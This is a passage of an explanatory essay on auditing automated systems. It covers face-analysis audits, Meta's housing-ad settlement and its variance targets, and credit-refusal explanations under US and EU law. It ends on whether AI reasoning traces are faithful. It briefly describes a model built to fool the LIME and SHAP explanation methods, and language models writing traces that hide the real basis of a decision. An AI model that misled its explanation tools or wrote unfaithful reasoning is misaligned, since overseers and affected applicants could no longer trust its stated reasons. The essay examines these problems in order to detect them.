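In 2017, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ offered customers software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They assembled their own pictures because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing test set and 86.2 percent of another, so software could score well on those sets and still fail often on darker faces.

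The three services each misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have an error rate of 50 percent on this task.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. By then, all three companies had released new versions. The researchers added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company, to the second audit.

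| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

The three companies' systems became more accurate overall as well as for darker-skinned women, with total error rates falling by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's system had a total error rate of 8.7 percent but was wrong about nearly a third of the darker-skinned women.

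### What else could explain the improvement

In August 2018, the error rates of Amazon and Kairos were still in the range where the other three companies had started. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, but if general progress explained the first three rows of the table, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates should have fallen too.

The check is incomplete because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before. We therefore cannot subtract their change in error rate from that of the other three companies, as Ho and colleagues did for restaurant grades. If Amazon's error rate had fallen by as much as IBM's, the smallest drop of the three, it would have started at 49 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. Kairos would have started at about 40 percent. An industry-wide improvement of that size is therefore very unlikely, although a smaller one may explain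 part of the change.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The companies in the first audit may already have had new versions in development. They also knew how the researchers had tested them, and could have tuned their software to posed portraits like those in the audit without improving as much on everyday snapshots. The group that the audit had singled out gained the most, but it also had the most room for improvement. With only five companies, one firm's release schedule could substantially affect the results.

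I still think the audit was the main cause for at least some of these companies. It had two advantages over the audits in New York. The researchers chose the test and ran it on every company's product, so customers could compare the results, whereas New York employers publish figures based on different applicants and sometimes on other employers' data. The bad publicity also fell on the companies that could retrain the software, not on their customers.

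Publicity doesn't always have this effect. When Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's results in January 2019, the company disputed them, arguing that labelling a face is a different task from identifying a person. In a 2023 update, *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, the researchers wrote that they still found it difficult to turn independent audits into corporate accountability.

These error rates are now out of date. IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire its feature for predicting a person's sex. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in 2020, first for a year and then indefinitely. IBM and Amazon acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one reason among several.

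In 2019, a US government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also published test results for 189 face recognition algorithms, broken down by sex, age and race or country of birth. Many of the algorithms produced false matches far more often in some groups than in others. These algorithms decide whether two photographs show the same person, so the results can't be used to extend the Gender Shades figures.

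### How an ad that targets nobody can miss half its audience

An advertiser on Facebook can choose to exclude nobody and still reach an audience that is mostly of one sex or race. This happens because Meta decides which of the eligible users see the ad. Each time there is space on someone's screen, its software holds an auction among the ads that could fill it, and the one with the highest total value wins:

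total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a sawmill advertises a job to all adults and bids $2 per click. Meta's model predicts that 3 percent of men and 1 percent of women would click, and the ad has a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.07 for a man and 0.03 for a woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.05 for everyone, the sawmill's ad wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it.

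The sawmill would have no easy way to notice, because Meta usually sets the bids within the advertiser's budget and does not tell the advertiser the bids or the predictions.

Researchers show that the skew comes from delivery by running several ads at once with the same audience settings and comparing who sees them. In one such study, the audience for lumber industry job ads was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience was 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads and 75 percent Black for taxi driver ads. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* also describes an experiment in which researchers ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. Only Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed by sex, so advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce the skew.

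Race is harder to measure because Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad. North Carolina's public voter records include both race and address, and Meta lets advertisers upload a list of people they want to reach. Researchers can therefore upload a list of Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and then infer viewers' race from Meta's report of where the ad appeared.

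### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory housing ads in 2018, and the Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lawsuit was the government's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides filed a settlement the same day, and a federal judge approved it within a week.

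Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people similar to their existing customers, and to build software, which became the Variance Reduction System, to make housing ad delivery more even.

The settlement did not yet include numerical targets. If the two sides had failed to agree on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have taken Meta to court, so Meta had a strong reason to negotiate. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension, and the settlement then ran until 27 June 2026.

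The targets limit an ad's variance. An impression is one display of an ad on one screen, and variance measures how far the distribution of an ad's impressions is from an expected distribution:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

A group's expected share is its share of the ads of any kind that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. Suppose a landlord's ad has an expected share of 55 percent for women and 45 percent for men. Meta shows it 1,000 times, 400 to women and 600 to men. The variance is ½ × (|0.55 − 0.40| + |0.45 − 0.60|), or 15 percent. To eliminate the variance, Meta would have to move 150 impressions from men to women.

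The Variance Reduction System measures this while the ad is running and changes the bids to correct it. In the landlord's case, it would tend to bid more for users like those the ad has reached too rarely and less for the others. The part that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, but uses both only to measure totals, with random noise added to protect privacy.

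### What the variance formula misses

The formula summarizes an ad's whole audience reasonably well, but it can hide how Meta treats small groups. If Black users' expected share of impressions is 10 percent and Meta shows them none, the variance can still be only 10 percent, which meets the looser of the settlement's two limits.

It also measures race and sex separately. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men are each expected to receive 25 percent of an ad's impressions. If Meta gives half the impressions to Black women and half to white men, both variances are zero, even though no Black man or white woman has seen the ad. New York's hiring law requires figures for combinations of sex and race, so an audit there would at least reveal this pattern.

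Another problem is that variance counts impressions instead of people, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions, but someone looking for a flat needs to see the ad at least once.

The Variance Reduction System corrects only for sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act also covers other characteristics, including disability and national origin. For those characteristics, the settlement limits the targeting options available to housing advertisers but sets no standard for how evenly Meta delivers the ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a proper remedy should cover every protected characteristic and extend to ads for services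 such as insurance, education and health care.

### Targets, reviewer and results

Each target is the share of housing ads that must stay within a variance limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and two reports by the outside reviewer give these figures:

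| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Its narrowest margin in these two periods was 1.2 points, for race in late 2023. By mid-2024 it was exceeding every target by more than 3 points.

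The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The settlement barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the matter. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse a compliance report and the data needed to check it.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the firm recalculated the variance of every housing ad from totals that Meta supplied, and that its results matched Meta's exactly. The firm also created artificial users and ads to test Meta's methods for sampling users and estimating their race.

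Meta estimates an ad's expected shares from a sample of about 6,000 eligible users. While following up Guidehouse's tests for the second check, the company discovered a fault that had left many samples too small. In data from late 2023, only 73.2 percent of samples contained all the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the fault could not have changed the verdict, because Meta had beaten the targets by more than the possible error. Guidehouse found that more than 99.9 percent of samples from May to August 2024 contained at least three-quarters of the users requested, up from 89.8 percent.

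Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data, ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs. If Meta had miscounted how many women saw an ad, Guidehouse would not have found the mistake by recalculating the variance from Meta's totals. The settlement did allow Guidehouse to request any further information it needed to verify the targets, and a judge could settle disputes over these requests.

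The court could also enforce the targets. If Meta missed them in two consecutive periods, the government could begin a formal dispute, and if at least 60 days of talks failed, it could ask the court to impose any remedy the law allowed. This was a much more serious threat than the fines under New York's hiring law. The government apparently never had to carry it out, since the Clearinghouse's record of the case, last updated in November 2025, lists no filing after January 2023.

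### Whether the remedy worked by showing ads to fewer people

Guidehouse's results show that Meta met its targets, but not how evenly it would have delivered the same ads without the new system. Imana and colleagues measured the difference the system made by running pairs of identical ads, one with the system on and one with it off.

Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. The researchers could not leave the label off a real housing ad without breaking Meta's rules, so they ran 36 pairs of ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and two universities, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing. They used 18 pairs to measure race and 18 to measure sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, using audiences with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

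Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10 percent in every pair and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 pairs without the system.

These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it was. The researchers could not see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the averaging can't explain why the Black share of the hair product's audience fell from 60–65 percent without the system to 43–44 percent with it. The settlement clearly changed how Meta's software behaved.

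On average, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per thousand people reached. The two effects are linked, because an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people when the cost per person rises.

A system can reduce variance without helping anybody. Suppose men and women each have an expected share of half, and Meta shows an ad 600 times to men and 400 times to women. If Meta stops showing the ad to men after 400 impressions, variance falls to zero but women gain nothing. This is called levelling down, and the settlement did not prohibit it. For the hair product, Imana and colleagues compared how many people each of six pairs of ads reached in each group, with three pairs by race and three by sex. In four of the six pairs, the number of people reached fell in both groups.

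This is decent evidence that levelling down happens, but weak evidence about how often it happens with housing. It comes from one ad for a product unrelated to housing, shown on small budgets in one state. The paired ads also had to use separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so other advertisers' bids could have differed between those audiences.

The researchers also found that a simpler method cost less than Meta's system. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people than Meta's system did, and it did so for every group. The method isn't a ready replacement, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure and most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. However, Meta could divide the budget for them using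 the estimates of race it already makes.

The researchers also identified a loophole in the targets, which count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while ignoring the largest 19 percent of ads. Using public data on political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that this would leave out 78.9 percent of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than a wider group that included smaller ads. That is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from it how ads with a million impressions did.

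### The same system without a binding target

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. Meta (2023) described it as a single system meant to make the audience for a housing, employment or credit ad more like the eligible audience. But the settlement's targets applied only to housing, and Meta did not publish any for jobs or credit.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with the other two labels:

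| How the ad was labelled | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special label, so the system was off | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit, where Meta applied the system voluntarily | 55–60% |
| Housing, where the settlement set targets | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the expected share at 42 percent. Under the voluntary version, variance stayed above 10 percent, so most of the skew remained.

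This is the most direct comparison available between a voluntary commitment and a binding one, since the company, the ad and the advertised remedy were the same in both cases. Meta already had software that could correct the skew but seems to have applied it much more weakly where no court could enforce a result. Meta may have had a legitimate reason, such as keeping costs down for employers, but it had not told advertisers or the public that the two versions would perform so differently.

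The test used a single ad and three audiences, so it should be repeated with real job ads before anyone treats the size of the gap as settled. Meta extended the system as it said it would, so this commitment, unlike the other voluntary ones discussed so far, would have passed a simple checklist.

### What happened after June 2026

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026. The court can no longer enforce it, and it no longer requires Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government had promised not to bring a related case under that law during the settlement, so it is now free to sue again over Meta's later conduct.

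Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared versions of Meta's help page on housing, employment and financial ads from 28 June and 1 August 2026 and found only layout changes. Meta's published instructions to advertisers therefore seem to have stayed the same for the first five weeks, but the company could switch off the bid adjustments without changing those instructions.

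The public record ended long before the deadline. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering the period up to August 2024. In January 2026, the department's separate page for compliance updates was still dated January 2025. Guidehouse may well have continued to report every four months, since the settlement required it to report to Meta and the government but did not require anyone to publish the results. If so, nearly two years of results remain unpublished.

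Outsiders don't need those reports to check whether Meta still corrects the skew. Imana and colleagues used only the tools that Meta offers to any advertiser. Rerunning the 72 ads in their main experiment would cost $1,440, at $20 an ad.

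## Explanations of automated credit decisions

The tests of face-labelling software and of Meta's ads measured results for whole groups, so they could not show why a system had decided against any one person. Lenders in the United States and the European Union must by law give that explanation to people they refuse. US law governs what the refusal notice contains, while EU law is meant to help the applicant contest the decision.

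### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

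*Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. This amounts to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful to how the decision was made. A lender can't meet it by copying the factors that lowered the applicant's score at a credit bureau, because the lender's own reasons may differ.

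A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Most of the guidance on applying these rules to AI has gone:

| Text | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation B's duty to give specific reasons, and the commentary on it | In force |
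| 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| 2023 circular on AI and the checklist of sample reasons | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and 2011 guidance on model risk | Rescinded in April 2026 |
| April 2026 guidance on model risk | Current, but not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents |
| November 2026 framework for bank examiners | Current, but sets no requirements; mainly for generative AI and agents |

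The CFPB said in its 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that ticking a box on the sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. Their withdrawal did not change the duty, since both points follow from the regulation and commentary, but it removed the clearest official warning to lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons.

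The newer guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is weak by design. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC's November framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). That criticism of the supervision is fair, but banks still have to give reasons. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although the framework recognises that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

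A separate change limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive for a refusal. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend this. An applicant may therefore learn that the model used a factor that mostly excludes women and have no claim under the regulation on that ground. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

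Colorado will go further than federal law from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then spot a mistyped income, for example.

### The European right and a ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to judge her finances inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK requested this information.

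The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman who was refused after an automated credit assessment and then given an explanation that appears to have been false. The credit-assessment firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and its information, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. But the profile used to refuse her had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that the firm's information contradicted the facts.

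The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. If the result CK received differs from the one the operator used, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the result the operator used.

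The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all this. But a company that claims a trade secret, or says the information includes other people's data, must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant sees. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access if it would reveal a trade secret.

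This lets someone other than the company compare an explanation with the real calculation, which few of the other disclosure laws do. But the process is very slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the firm had given her nothing new. The Court of Justice did not rule on what the firm owed her until February 2025.

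The right to this information applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Lenders could have avoided it by saying that an employee made the final choice, the same loophole as in New York's hiring law. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes two developments that narrow this loophole. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment merely "involves" automated processing. After only two weeks, it is too early to know how lenders are responding.

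### From a score to a reason on a notice

A model may use hundreds of factors, so lenders need a way to choose the few that go on the notice. A common method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In lending, the factors are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and a reference group's.

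The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and |S| is the number of factors in a set *S*. The sum runs over every *S* that excludes factor *i*, including the empty set. The value v(S) is the model's estimate when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the reference group's. The second bracket is how much the estimate rises when factor *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights these rises so that the result is their average over every order in which the factors could join.

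Suppose the bank's model uses only the length of an applicant's credit history and how much of her card limit she has used. It estimates her risk of default at 13 percent and refuses her, because the threshold is 12. The bank can compare her with all applicants or with those it only just approved:

| Values taken from the applicant | Estimate, if the rest come from the average applicant | Estimate, if the rest come from applicants just approved |
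|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 11% |
| Credit history only | 7% | 12.5% |
| Card balances only | 8% | 11.3% |
| Both | 13% | 13% |

With two factors, each weight in the formula is ½. Compared with the average applicant, the contributions are:

credit history = ½ × (7 − 5) + ½ × (13 − 8) = 3.5 points

card balances = ½ × (8 − 5) + ½ × (13 − 7) = 4.5 points

Together they account for the whole 8-point gap between 5 and 13 percent. The bank lists the largest contribution first, so her notice gives "balances on credit cards" and then "length of credit history".

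Now the bank repeats the calculation with the applicants it only just approved:

credit history = ½ × (12.5 − 11) + ½ × (13 − 11.3) = 1.6 points

card balances = ½ × (11.3 − 11) + ½ × (13 − 12.5) = 0.4 points

The order of the two factors has reversed, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. The narrowly approved applicants also had high balances, so she differs from them mainly in her short history. Neither order is wrong, because each comes from comparing her with a different group. The CFPB's commentary accepts both reference groups for choosing reasons from a scoring system. With two factors, the lender's choice of group affects only their order, but with 30 factors and room for four on the notice, it can determine which ones appear.

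The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors form 1,048,576 possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that work only for particular kinds of model.

### Scorecards and statements of what to change

A simple enough model needs no separate explanation. Suppose the bank used a scorecard instead, on which everyone starts with 120 points and needs 100 to be approved. The bank deducts 15 points for a credit history under two years and 10 for card balances above 80 percent of the limit. The applicant has both problems, so she scores 95 and is refused. Anyone with the scorecard can see how many points she lost for each problem and that fixing either one would have been enough.

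The other alternative is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result. The bank could write, "We would have approved your application if you had used 80 percent of your card limit instead of 90." The Court of Justice suggested that such information could be sufficient in CK's case. A counterfactual is more useful to the applicant than "balances on credit cards", because she can't work out from that phrase how much to repay.

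The bank can also check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the same model. Usually, though, many counterfactuals are true. A longer credit history would have got the applicant her loan too, but telling her to wait two years, while accurate, would be much less helpful than telling her to pay off her card. A lender could also cite card balances to avoid mentioning a more embarrassing factor. The bank may have replaced the model by the time she has paid off her card, so doing so may no longer get her the loan.

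### Different reasons for the same decision

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered such disagreement. The researchers then applied up to six methods to models trained on four datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants, and compared the factors that each method ranked highest for the same prediction. The methods often chose different factors or ranked them differently. When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, most relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

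Some disagreement is harmless, as with the two reference groups, but an explanation can also obscure the factor that mattered most. Suppose high card balances add 4 points to an applicant's risk and a short history adds 3. If the model records the balances twice, as money owed and as credit still available, the calculation may split the 4 points evenly between them. The notice then lists the short history first, although the balances added more risk. Lenders can avoid this by grouping related factors, but someone has to decide which ones belong together.

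A dishonest lender could also design a model to mislead the methods used to explain it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two of the most popular methods. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both feed the model invented applicants made by altering real ones. For the German loan data, the researchers built a model that judged real applicants only by their sex but switched to a harmless factor whenever an application looked invented. The explanations then tended to present the harmless factor as the main reason, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

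No lender is known to have done this, and it would be fraud. The experiment matters more for regulators, because an examiner who sees only the explanations can't rule out discrimination. With access to the model, the examiner could look for it directly by changing only the recorded sex on real applications and running them again.

Even honest lenders need to test whether the reasons they give applicants are accurate. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from the non-profit research group FinRegLab, says that lenders can validate whether a particular technique is reliable in the context where they use it. One simple test is to improve the factors named on a sample of notices and run those applications again. If the estimates hardly move, the notices name the wrong factors. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons but doesn't require them to run a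 test like this.

Even a faithful explanation describes only what the model did. If a bank mistypes an applicant's income and denies credit because of the error, a faithful notice will correctly list income as the reason, even though the decision was wrong.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Most experiments on this question study people, such as loan officers, who use an AI system's advice to make decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

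In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent with the answer, then fell to 48.8 percent with the explanation, even though their confidence rose. The researchers told them the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. One weakness of the experiment is that participants had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation and may have been reluctant to change it.

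Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown alongside explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. This analysis was exploratory, so the details need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

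The type of explanation may matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. But an employee who reviews refusals under the new European rules has little reason to doubt a fluent explanation of why the system was right. Banks could instead have the reviewer judge the application before seeing the system's answer, although this takes more time.

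We learn much less about applicants from these experiments, because the participants were usually judging somebody else's case or a general question, whereas an applicant knows her own finances better than the bank does. If the notice cites missed payments and she has never missed one, she can spot the mistake without understanding the model. This is probably the greatest practical benefit of the American duty, and it depends on the notice being specific. There seems to be no good count of how many refused applicants find an error this way and get the decision reversed.

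### Has the duty changed the models?

There is some evidence that the duty to give reasons affects which models companies build. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax introduced NeuroDecision, a scoring system based on a neural network. Neural networks are normally very hard to interpret, but Equifax constrained this one so that each factor could push the score in only one direction. An ordinary network might treat a longer credit history as good for one person and bad for another, which would produce confusing notices. Equifax advertised that the system could generate reasons that met the legal requirements.

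This is a change in the system itself, which most of the earlier cases lacked. But the evidence is one company's account of one product, and lenders have other reasons to prefer predictable models, including the bank guidance that regulators rescinded in April. No study appears to have compared similar lenders with and without a duty to explain. Other lenders have kept complex models and adapted their notices instead, the approach FinRegLab's factsheet discusses.

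The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should not be free to choose a black box over a readable model when the decision is important. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the model, it could replace it. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box for home-equity loans and then explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

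The main objection to Rudin's argument is that readable models won't always be as accurate as complex ones. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods predicted default better than logistic regression, which is the industry's standard and fairly readable. Even a small difference in accuracy matters to a large lender. If it handles a million applications a year and the complex model is right half a percentage point more often, that is 5,000 more correct decisions, some of them loans to people whom the simpler model would have refused. However, the comparison doesn't refute Rudin, because other readable models can be more accurate than logistic regression.

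Readable models may not help people notice errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb.

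That is a good reason not to expect much from showing a scorecard to a busy loan officer, but it doesn't weaken the case for faithful explanations. A court or examiner can check the reasons on a notice against a scorecard by addition, but with a black box they first have to decide which explanation method to trust.

Rudin's view seems right as a starting point for credit, because lenders already have to state their reasons accurately and their data are mostly tables of meaningful figures. Regulators could reasonably require a lender that wants to use a black box to build the best readable model it can, test both models on the same past applications and keep the results for its examiner. If the black box is much more accurate, the lender has a strong case for using it. American bank regulators do not currently require this comparison.

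## Reasoning traces as explanations

Reasoning models, a type of language model that companies have offered since 2024, write out their working before they answer, and people can read that text as an explanation. A lender, by contrast, works out its reasons for a refusal after its model has scored the applicant. No law required developers to make reasoning models write out their working. They did it because models solve harder problems when they write down intermediate steps, and readable reasoning was a by-product.

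A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token by passing through a stack of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it has to write something. Suppose a model can do one multiplication per token and has to find 17 × 24 × 3. It writes 408, takes that number as input, multiplies it by 3 and writes 1,224. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a reasoning trace to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem.

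The trace is therefore part of the calculation. If the model had written 418 instead of 408, it would have answered 1,254. An explanation written afterwards does not affect the answer. If a user later asked how it reached 1,224, the model could describe ordinary long multiplication even if it had used a different method.

A reasoning trace leaves out everything that happens inside the model's layers. The model may compute its answer before it writes the first word, then write an argument for that answer. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't teach the models to describe accurately how they reached them. For example, a model that screens loan applications could mark an applicant down for her postcode but write a trace that discusses only her card balances.

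### Who can read the trace

Most users of commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning trace, usually written by another model. OpenAI has shown summaries since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic displayed the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but began summarising long traces when it released Claude 4 that May. Google switched to summaries the same month. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 can read the full trace.

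Developers have a commercial reason to hide raw traces, because rivals can use them to train their own models. OpenAI also gave a safety reason in 2024. It wanted to avoid training the trace to please users or follow content rules, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves users relying on a summary they can't check against the original. The summary may omit something important even if the trace is faithful.

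OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80 percent of reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks that the UK AI Security Institute ran before the model's release in September. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access to raw traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see them on two of its three days with Astra and had no access to those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

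### Testing faithfulness with a hint

To test a trace, researchers change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check the trace for any mention of what they changed. They test it indirectly because there is no complete record of the model's reasoning, in a form people can read, to compare it with.

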